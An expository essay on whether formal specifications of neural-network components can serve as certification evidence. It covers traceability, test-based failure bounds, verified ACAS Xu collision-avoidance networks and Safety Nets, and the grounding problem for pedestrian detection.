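# Formal Specification of Learned Components as Certification Evidence

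## What certification asks of a specification

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of which outputs a component may produce for which inputs. Formal verification proves that a component meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Such a proof can form part of the evidence for certification, in which an authority accepts that an aircraft, a train or a medical device meets the safety rules for its use. Engineers developed these methods for handwritten programs, but they now also build parts of such systems by training, usually by fitting a neural network to examples. A learned component may locate a runway in a camera image or turn a spoken instruction into a command, and nobody has managed to specify the right output for every image or sentence. How useful a proof about such a component is to an authority depends on the role of specifications in certification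 generally.

### From hazards to code

Certification of conventional software starts at the level of the whole system. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the process for cars. It begins with hazards, which are events or states of the whole vehicle that could lead to a crash, such as following another car too closely. Engineers write safety goals to counter the hazards, then refine the goals into functional requirements, technical requirements and finally hardware and software requirements. Programmers then write code to meet the software requirements. At each step someone checks the new document or code against the document above it, and testers run the result. A written argument called the safety case connects all these steps, from hazards to test results.

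In aviation, engineers grade each aircraft function by how severe its loss would be, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and the grade determines how strictly they must develop the software behind it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group that included Airbus, Thales and Renault. For the most critical software, engineers must trace every system requirement through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code and tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly, as Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*.

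Authorities also set numerical targets, but for functions of the aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the example of a flight-control function that may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Nobody shows that the code meets this target by running it and counting failures. According to Salay and Czarnecki, certification relies on the principle that sufficient rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level. Most of that rigour consists of comparing something with a written statement of what it should be, so this approach depends heavily on the specification.

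### When behaviour comes from data

Training breaks the chain of traceable requirements near the bottom. A hazard analysis can still yield the requirement that a vehicle detect pedestrians in its path, but below it, engineers collect labelled images and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs largely agree with the labels. Nobody writes low-level requirements, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) find the break in the same place, since the data encode the lower-level requirements and, for functions such as perception, engineers cannot readily trace a written requirement into the data.

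Zietsman attributes much of the difficulty to non-determinism. That explanation fits a language model that picks its words partly at random, but not an image classifier with fixed weights, which normally returns the same output for the same image. The classifier is repeatable enough for testing, but no document states what its output should be.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot serve as the specification. A specification constrains a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set lists finitely many, may not represent the rest, and tends to include few dangerous situations because these are rare. Agreement with the training data is also weak evidence of correctness, since training is designed to produce it. Delseny and colleagues instead say that developers must treat the dataset as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness, completeness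 and consistency, because for some functions the data may be the only available statement of intent. The two positions are still close, because both groups would agree that a dataset leaves open what should happen between the points it contains, even though it can fix the right answer at those points.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in the main automotive software-safety standard remain usable when a specification or a readable implementation is missing, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even when people can understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, about three quarters of the verification methods become unusable, while testing is hardly affected. The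 exact figures deserve little trust because they rest on the two researchers' own judgement of each method, but a neural network for perception usually lacks both a specification and a readable implementation. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), European aviation guidance for learned components still calls for verification against a formal specification, alongside numerical bounds on how well the component performs on new data.

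### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual way to write a specification for a component F is as a pair of conditions. The precondition picks out the legal inputs, and the postcondition relates each legal input to its acceptable outputs. F meets the specification if

for every input x: if pre(x) holds, then post(x, F(x)) holds.

Inputs that fail the precondition place no demand on F at all.

Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it admits exactly one output for each legal input. For example, a component might receive a distance reading and decide whether a car should brake. The precondition is that the reading lies between 0 and 200 metres. The postcondition is that the output is "brake" if the reading is 40 metres or less and "continue" otherwise. These two conditions determine the output for every legal reading, so a programmer could write the component from them.

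A partial specification leaves some outputs open. For a component that reports whether a camera image shows a pedestrian, one of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is that a pedestrian must be less than eight feet tall. The component must therefore not report taller objects as pedestrians, but either answer is allowed for everything else. A component that reported "no pedestrian" for every image would satisfy this specification. A proof that a component meets a partial specification can therefore be correct and still provide little evidence of safety. The same is true of a specification whose precondition admits only a few easy inputs. Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, and to add requirements on the dataset to cover some of what it leaves open.

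### When a proof counts as evidence

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the verification question as

E, M ⊨ P

which reads "in environment E, component M satisfies property P". M is the program or network. P is the property to prove, which plays the part of the postcondition. E collects the assumptions about everything M interacts with, including the assumptions about its inputs that a precondition expresses. The attraction over testing is that one proof covers every case that E allows, with no need to try them individually.

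A verifier's output is not enough for certification on its own. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), a proposal for linking verification and validation (V&V) results to requirements, treats neural-network verifiers as generators of evidence that someone must then connect to a stated requirement. That connection holds only if P captures what safety requires, the proof method is sound, and the assumptions in E are true in use.

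The braking component shows how each condition can fail separately. Suppose the car needs 35 metres to stop and its distance sensor is accurate to within 5 metres. Braking at a reading of 40 metres is then just early enough, so a proof that the component brakes whenever the reading is 40 metres or less looks like good evidence.

- **The property can be wrong.** On a wet road the car needs 50 metres to stop. The component does exactly what the proof says and the car hits the obstacle.
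- **The proof method can be unsound**, meaning that it can declare a false property proved. A verifier that reasons about exact real numbers may overlook the rounding in the computer that runs the component, and rounding near the threshold can turn "brake" into "continue".
- **The input assumptions can fail.** In fog the sensor reads 8 metres too long, so the component brakes with 32 metres left.

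Learned components make the proof method slower and more intricate, but they do not change what soundness means. Levy and Perl point out that proving properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which implies that no known method is fast on every network. But a method that runs out of time yields no proof, so it gives no false assurance. The serious doubts about using formal specifications as evidence for learned components concern the property and the input assumptions.

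*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) observes that good specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded, and that AI makes them harder to write. For components that perceive their surroundings, *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls the task "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The braking component's property was easy to write because its input was a distance. If the input were a photograph, the property would have to state which arrangements of pixels show an obstacle within 40 metres.

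Input assumptions are similarly hard to specify. An engineer can bound a distance or a speed with two numbers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) notes that it is much less straightforward to describe the set of images that an image-based controller can be expected to receive. Developers can declare a component's operational design domain, the conditions under which it should work, but a phrase like "daylight, no snow" does not translate into a set of pixel values.

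Wing makes this assumption explicit by replacing E with D, a description of the data, so that the question becomes D, M ⊨ P. D has to cover unseen data, and the natural way to describe such data is to reuse the assumptions that went into building M. Any gap in those assumptions would then affect both the network and the proof. Wing suggests checking D by separate statistical means, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it. Conventional verification also has to take E and P on trust, but D is much harder to scrutinize. An engineer can read and dispute a one-line assumption about a sensor, but has no comparable way to read a distribution over images.

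### How many images there are

A small greyscale camera might produce images of 28 × 28 pixels, with each of the 784 pixels at one of 256 brightness levels. That allows 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, distinct images. A machine that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) uses images of this size and notes that nobody can test them all.

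In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) consider colour images of 1200 × 1200 pixels, of which there are more than 10^6,000,000. Nearly all of these look like static, so the count overstates the problem. For the images a camera could actually capture, they cite a very conservative lower bound of 10^400, which is still far too many to test.

A large input space does not by itself rule out a proof. A program that takes two 64-bit integers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and verification tools can handle such programs because a short formula describes all the inputs at once. A proof over all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ small images is conceivable for the same reason, with the precondition that every pixel lies between 0 and 255. But this precondition is useless for most purposes, because hardly any interesting property holds for both random noise and street scenes. No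 one has a formula for the realistic images, which are the ones that matter.

### What a clean test run establishes

Where neither proof nor exhaustive testing is available, engineers can test a sample and bound the error rate. Suppose that a component fails with unknown probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can reject every value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

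p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this exact 95% upper bound for small clinical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is above roughly 30. This approximation is known as the rule of three. If failures occur, the same binomial reasoning gives a higher bound. For example, one failure in a large number of trials raises it from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

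Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests that try to draw harmful answers out of AI models. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials. A public benchmark of 520 prompts, all answered harmlessly, lowers the bound to 0.57%, and reaching 0.1% would take 2,995 trials. The same 520 clean results barely distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a clean run is quite likely under either rate.

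The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A flawless component and one that fails once in 200 trials can both pass 300 tests, and both then receive a bound of 1%. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more common than they are. Carter and Woolson worry more about the opposite mistake, where researchers conclude that a treatment is harmless because they saw no harm in a few patients.

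Testing alone cannot practically show that the most critical functions are reliable enough. If each hour of operation counts as one trial, showing a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. This is a large part of why aviation relies on requirements and traceability for its software, and why a proof would be very valuable where one is possible.

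Sampling has one advantage over proof in that it needs no general statement of the correct output, because a person can look at each test image and label it. But it still depends on assumptions about the inputs. The bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and a thousand consecutive frames from one drive are far from independent. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most image datasets don't meet these conditions, because their makers choose categories and fill them with whatever search engines or photographers supply. A larger collection gathered in the same way keeps the same bias. They conclude that held-out test sets in general have little statistical foundation. That seems too strong for data recorded in actual operation, and they allow a similar exception themselves. A hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes for a year has a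 reasonable random sample of its own future X-rays, provided that they change little from year to year, but not of another hospital's.

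## A learned component that can be specified: aircraft collision avoidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems, to replace the system that large commercial aircraft carry today. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, ACAS X recommends a manoeuvre to the aircraft carrying it (the ownship). ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, advises climbs and descents, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce this advice, and these networks are the clearest case of a learned component with a complete specification.

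### From a decision model to a table

The designers of ACAS X wrote a model of encounters and had a computer work out the best advice from it, rather than writing rules such as "if the intruder is on the left, turn right". The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward R(s, a) for taking an action in a state, and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′ one second later.

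Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, published two simplified open-source versions, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, because parts of the real system were not public. HorizontalCAS has five actions: "clear of conflict", which asks for no manoeuvre, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The reward penalises alerts, changes of direction and near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft lose vertical separation and come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The model gives each aircraft's turn rate its middle value with probability 0.5 and each extreme with probability 0.25.

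The computer starts with a score Q(s, a) of zero for every state and action, then repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

The new score is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected score of the best action one second later, where γ is a discount factor. Once the scores converge, the advisory for a state is the action with the highest score.

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). After engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it still had 120 million grid points with five scores each, which took up more than 2 GB. Older certified avionics would need a table smaller than about 120 MB. Modern computers can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and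 expensive.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. With ordinary training, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close. They then penalized errors more heavily if the errors could change which action ranked first, and the figure rose to 90–94%. The network needed 2.4 MB, and its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of all states. It was also fifty times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks and used only one at a time.

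### Seven inputs with known meanings

The horizontal system has seven inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, take the operating ranges from those used in training:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
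| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −π to π radians |
| v_own | ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | the five advisories |

Each input is bounded for a simple reason. When the other aircraft is more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) away, the advisory is always "clear of conflict". Angles are limited to a full circle, speeds are limited to what aircraft can reach, and the previous advisory comes from the system's own memory. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) attributes the ease of specifying ACAS Xu to its small number of inputs and their explicit meanings.

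Even here, variables need careful definition. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes τ as the time to the closest point of approach, while Julian and colleagues define it as the time until vertical separation is lost. For two aircraft at the same altitude and ten miles apart, τ could be over a minute by the first definition but is zero by the second. One sentence in a requirements document is enough to specify which definition applies.

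### What Reluplex proved

Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements on them directly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such properties for the 45 prototype networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

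In these networks the lowest score marks the best action, so the property forbids the system from ignoring the intruder.

Reluplex is a solver that looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. If none exists, the property holds. Each node in these networks computes a weighted sum and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The sums and the property are linear, and simplex, a standard algorithm, handles linear constraints efficiently. The ReLUs are harder because each has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases.

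The solver avoids trying most of these combinations. It gives each ReLU one variable for the value going in and another for the value coming out, and at first allows the two to be inconsistent. Simplex finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. The solver then corrects a ReLU whose variables are inconsistent and repairs any linear constraint that this breaks. It splits the problem into a ReLU's two cases only after correcting that ReLU five times. It also keeps narrowing the possible range of each variable, which often rules out one of a ReLU's cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The search ends either with a counterexample or with a contradiction in every branch, which proves the property.

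Six of the ten properties held on every network to which they applied, though four of those six applied to only one network each. The first property held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. The solver also ran out of time on the seventh property, which states that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

The remaining two properties were false. The second property states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The error was therefore in the property. The eighth property failed on an input where the network disagreed with the table, so the network was wrong and needed retraining.

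The proofs may also be unsound, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It included checks to keep rounding errors small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these do not guarantee soundness. Solvers have improved since, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. However, people still have to specify the properties that these solvers check.

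The properties also cover few situations, which is a more serious limitation. Julian and Kochenderfer call them "sanity checks", and the third property shows why. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the 300-foot band in less than a sixth of a second. The system gives one advisory per second, so most such encounters never produce an input that the property covers. When one does, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the ownship only about 20 feet sideways.

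Bak and Tran tested the prototype networks together with a model of aircraft motion, working backwards from near collisions to see how they could arise. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system. They still found encounters that began outside the system's range and ended in a near collision, so the proofs of individual properties had not established that the system was safe.

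### Using the table as the specification

A short list of properties leaves most advisories open, but the table gives an answer for every state on its grid. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore treated the table itself as the specification. Their design, which later work calls a Safety Net, combines a network with a store of exceptions:

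1. Engineers train the network on the whole table. They also test it on the whole table, since the aim is to copy a known function and there are no unseen cases to generalise to.
2. They compare the network's advisory with the table's across the entire input space.
3. Wherever the two differ, or a verification tool cannot confirm that they agree, they store the relevant part of the table.
4. In flight, a check module looks in the store first. If the current input is there, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

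The combined system agrees with the table no matter how poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the store larger. The training set contains every grid point, so the objection that a training set is an incomplete specification does not apply here.

Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. To keep the number of boxes manageable, they fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and set τ to zero, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. They checked each box first with DeepPoly, a fast but approximate tool, and used exact solvers, including Reluplex, where DeepPoly was inconclusive. The two network designs they selected agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The networks took up more than 100 MB and the stored exceptions less than 1 MB.

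In August 2026 researchers at the German Aerospace Center applied the idea to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They tried different network sizes and designs, then ran the best ones on every grid point. The networks reproduced at least 97% of each table:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
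| Points where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions to store (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks and store | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from a 4 GiB table | about 860-fold | about 18-fold |

The reductions are smaller than they appear, because the 4 GiB figure is for the full ACAS X, while HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS cover only part of the conditions in the ACAS X standards. Julian and Kochenderfer give 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB for the two systems' own tables. Compared with those, the reductions are roughly eightfold and fivefold. Those tables also hold a score for every action, whereas the new networks pick only the best one. A plain array with one byte per grid point would store the same advisories in about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, in each case less than the Safety Net. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* estimates that a more compact store would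 bring VerticalCAS down to 20 MiB, less than the array. The HorizontalCAS networks alone take 3.22 MiB, so no improvement to the store could make that Safety Net smaller than the array.

The argument for saving memory therefore depends on the full system, whose horizontal grid would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each HorizontalCAS network. The study did not build a Safety Net at that scale. The argument for correctness does not depend on size, provided that engineers can still check every point.

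### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point, and the two studies deal with this differently. Suppose the grid has points at bearings of 0° and 9°, and the table advises a strong right turn at both. A network could match the table at both points and still advise a strong left turn at 4°, which checking only the grid points would not reveal.

Damour and colleagues rule it out by proof. For each box, the tools must show that at every point inside, the network can give only advisories that the table gives for that box. In the example, between 0° and 9° the network could then advise only a strong right turn. The requirement is looser where the corners of a box have different advisories, because the network may then give any of them at any point in the box. The table has no entries between its grid points, so engineers had to choose a rule for what counts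 as agreement there.

The German Aerospace Center's version never runs the network between grid points. It moves each input to the nearest grid point, so an intruder at 4° counts as one at 0°. With this rounding step, the system has a complete specification in Salay and Czarnecki's sense:

for every state s within the declared ranges, F(s) is the action a with the highest Q(g(s), a),

where g(s) is the grid point nearest to s. Apart from ties, this fixes one output for each legal input, and running the system on every grid point is enough to check it.

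Rounding inputs to the grid makes the advice coarser. The HorizontalCAS grid has 9° steps in bearing, so at a range of 20,000 feet, rounding can shift the intruder's apparent position sideways by nearly 1,600 feet, three times the distance that defines a near collision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes rounding as a departure from the original tables, which it says interpolate between scores. But Julian and colleagues write that the ACAS Xu table also used the nearest grid point, so the departure may be small for that system. The Safety Nets guarantee of 100% correct output means that the output matches the table at the rounded input. It does not ensure that this output is good advice for the real input, and extending the guarantee to continuous regions remains future work.

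### Whether the table is right

Pagetti (2023), who worked on the 2021 design, describes the system's intended function as "the intruder should not enter in the ownship envelope", the protected space around the aircraft. A Safety Net guarantees agreement with the table, but an intruder can still enter the envelope when the system follows the table.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used equations of aircraft motion to prove a theorem about which advisories are safe. They compared it with the advisories of the then-current version of ACAS X, and in some cases the two conflicted. A network that copied the ACAS X table perfectly would copy its unsafe advisories too. The later *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* identifies the encounter geometries in which the advice is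 safe, under a precise set of assumptions.

Simulations also show that the table is imperfect. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found 1.55 near collisions per 10,000 encounters with the original table and 1.27 with the network. They attribute the network's better result to its smoother behaviour between grid points. Some of the network's disagreements with the table may therefore have been improvements, and a Safety Net would have reversed them. They also found that the table too often declared an encounter over and then resumed its alerts, so its scores had to change.

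For the vertical system, engineers judge the table mainly by large simulations. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, far more than any test fleet could fly. The encounters come from a statistical model of European air traffic, so the results are only as reliable as that model. The evidence that the network's specification is right is therefore statistical, even though the specification itself is exact.

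The other outside assumption is that the inputs are accurate. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HorizontalCAS avoids near collisions if both aircraft stay within strict turning limits. When they allowed position errors of up to 5%, they could no longer prove this, because the network might keep reversing its advice until the aircraft met. Their method overestimates what can happen, so the failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe, but the original guarantee did depend on accurate measurements.

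ACAS Xu has a way to handle uncertain measurements. A filter produces several possible states s_i, each with a weight b(s_i), and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ_i b(s_i) Q(s_i, a).

This calculation needs a score for every action. The 2026 networks were trained to identify only the best action, which makes them easier to check but leaves them without these scores. A full system would have to restore the scores or handle sensor error in some other way.

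The specification does not cover the sensors. The 2026 study assumes that both aircraft carry equipment that broadcasts their positions. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that the network is given the intruder's existence and position, which bypasses the problem of perception. If a drone had to find the intruder with a camera, the proof would still hold for the network's inputs, but it would not show that those inputs described a real aircraft.

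### The conditions that made specification possible

The most important condition is that a reference answer existed before the network did. Engineers had a model of how aircraft move and a reward that expressed what they wanted, so they could compute the best action for each state. They used the network to store those answers in less memory. This condition limits how widely the approach applies, because a team that already has a correct answer for every input often doesn't need a learned component. Collision avoidance was an exception because old avionics had too little memory to hold the full set of answers.

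The inputs also had to be few, bounded and defined independently of the network. An engineer can explain what a range of 5,000 feet means, measure it with another instrument and dispute a requirement that mentions it. With three to five continuous inputs, a grid of manageable size can cover the whole input space. Each further input multiplies the number of grid points, and the full version of ACAS Xu is already hard to cover this way. Engineers also need either a proof over boxes or a rounding step to handle the states between grid points, since otherwise the specification covers only the points themselves.

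Finally, other evidence had to support the table and the sensors. Engineers flight-tested ACAS Xu in 2014, two years before researchers first published a network that copied its table, and standards bodies published requirements for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) could therefore base their certification argument for the hybrid design on agreement with the table. They relied on a draft standard, however, and presented the argument as their own view.

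## Why perception has no complete specification

A car that brakes for pedestrians needs a component that takes a camera image and reports whether it shows one. Salay and Czarnecki write this component as a function

Pedestrian: images → {yes, no}

whose precondition is always true, because the camera may deliver any image. A complete specification would have to fix the right answer for every one of them. For collision avoidance, engineers could compute the right answers from a model of how aircraft move. No comparable model relates pixel values to pedestrians.

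The argument that nobody can supply a complete specification has four premises:

1. A complete specification of a yes/no classifier amounts to a condition that holds for exactly those images that show a pedestrian.
2. Every condition that people have proposed leaves out some pedestrians or lets in other things.
3. The conditions use words such as "leg" and "head", which have no definition over pixels either.
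4. Replacing those words with simpler ones only produces more words that lack such a definition.

The first premise follows from the meaning of "complete". The other three rest on experience with failed attempts, so the argument can make its conclusion very plausible but cannot prove it.

### A sufficient condition and a necessary one

A condition C is sufficient if C(I) implies Pedestrian(I) = yes for every image I. It is necessary if Pedestrian(I) = yes implies C(I). Salay and Czarnecki give an example of each. Their sufficient condition is that the image shows an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. It misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is hidden behind something. Their necessary condition is the eight-foot height limit, which rules out lamp posts and lorries but not dogs, bins or post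 boxes.

Salay and Czarnecki admit that even in these roles the conditions are only very likely to hold. A shop-window mannequin meets the first, and Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, would have failed the second. Height is also hard to estimate from a single image, since a nearby doll and a distant adult can cover the same pixels.

The two conditions still leave a gap. A wheelchair user and a post box both fail the first condition and meet the second, so the specification allows either answer for each. Engineers can narrow the gap with extra clauses, such as "or seated in a wheelchair", but to close it they would need one condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that human categories lack such a condition. Rules capture these categories only in part, and people need examples for the rest.

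In first-order logic, they write the sufficient condition as

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′.

This formula is weaker than the English sentence. It omits the standing posture, and Connected does not include the head h, so an image with a head separated from the body would satisfy it. These omissions are easy to correct because anyone can compare the formula with the sentence, but the vocabulary is much harder to fix.

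### From words to pixels

The formula Ped1 defines "pedestrian" in terms of four other concepts that nobody can specify either. For example, deciding whether an array of pixels satisfies Ped1 requires a definition of Leg that applies to pixels. Legs come in trousers and skirts, in shadow, from the front and from the side, so defining "leg" raises the same problem as defining "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

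Engineers could train a leg detector and use its output to define what counts as a leg. The formula would then apply to images, but a proof would show only that the pedestrian detector agrees with the leg detector and others like it, all of which may be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki suggest something close to this, a Deformable Part Model, which represents the body as a frame of movable parts that a program tries to fit to the pixels. A person can inspect this frame, which is an advantage over a neural network, but developers train the model partly from examples, so the specification still depends on data.

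Delseny and colleagues make a similar point using a dictionary. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that mistake, but "person" is vague, and its definition leads to "human", which is no better. They conclude that replacing each term with a supposedly more basic one never reaches a fixed point. They also note that excluding wheelchair users is simply an error, which a reviewer can catch, but correcting such errors leaves the vagueness in place.

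The dictionary problem and the grounding problem are related but separate. A committee could solve the dictionary problem by agreeing on a precise legal definition of a pedestrian, covering wheelchairs, skateboards and people climbing out of cars, but engineers would still have no way to apply that definition to pixels.

Two groups use the phrase "semantic gap" for this difficulty, with different meanings. Delseny and colleagues mean the gap between a concept in the specification, such as "human", and the data the system receives, such as an image or text. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method for building safety cases, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) mean the gap between what people intend the outputs to be and the explicit requirements that developers work from. They attribute this gap to transferring perception from an accountable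 person to a machine. A driving instructor never has to define "pedestrian" for a pupil, because the pupil already knows what one is. Hawkins and colleagues think that even a credible set of concrete safety requirements, let alone a complete one, is very hard to formalise in an open setting.

### The argument since 2012

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012) seem to have been the first to make this argument for cars, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. They worked for the supplier Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD, and wrote just after the release of ISO 26262, the main automotive functional-safety standard. They observe that antilock brakes and stability control rely on physical models of the vehicle that are good enough to yield complete technical specifications. A system that reacts to traffic also has to interpret what its sensors pick up.

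Spanfelner and colleagues start from the safety goal that the car must not brake hard unintentionally. To make "unintentionally" testable, engineers might require that the emergency brake stay off if the system detects no obstacle. They then have to define an obstacle, perhaps as an object on a certain trajectory, and then define an object. For object recognition, the researchers say that engineers know a correct classification exists for every input but have only samples of it, and they call such a model underspecified.

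In their account, this breaks the chain of requirements between the safety goals and the software. Engineers can still verify that the learning algorithm runs correctly and that each artificial neuron computes what it should, but these checks do not show that the trained network recognises obstacles.

Later authors mostly repeat the conclusion without arguing for it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* suggests that writing a specification may even be impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human. *VERIFAI* says in a single sentence that writing a specification may be impossible, and gives this as a reason to specify the whole system instead. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, reach the same conclusion about images and text, and say that researchers have therefore concentrated on proving that small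 changes to an input do not change the output. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, call complete specification in advance "unrealistic".

Wider research on requirements for machine learning has not produced a workaround either. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the field as still immature, with little empirical evidence about which techniques work.

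### Three different claims

"Perception has no specification" can mean that no specification exists, that nobody can write one down, or that nobody can check a network against one in reasonable time. These claims need different evidence, and the pedestrian examples are mainly relevant to the second.

In the literal sense, a complete specification does exist. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, and any assignment of "yes" or "no" to all of them is a complete specification. The small greyscale camera with 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images has 2 to the power 256⁷⁸⁴ such assignments. Some of them presumably match what people mean by "pedestrian" wherever people have a clear view. Spanfelner and colleagues assume that a correct relation exists.

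A narrower version of the claim holds. A person and a life-size photograph of that person on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels, but only the person is a pedestrian, so no function of the image alone can give the true answer in both cases. A specification for such images must either require a cautious answer or refer to the scene in front of the camera as well as the image.

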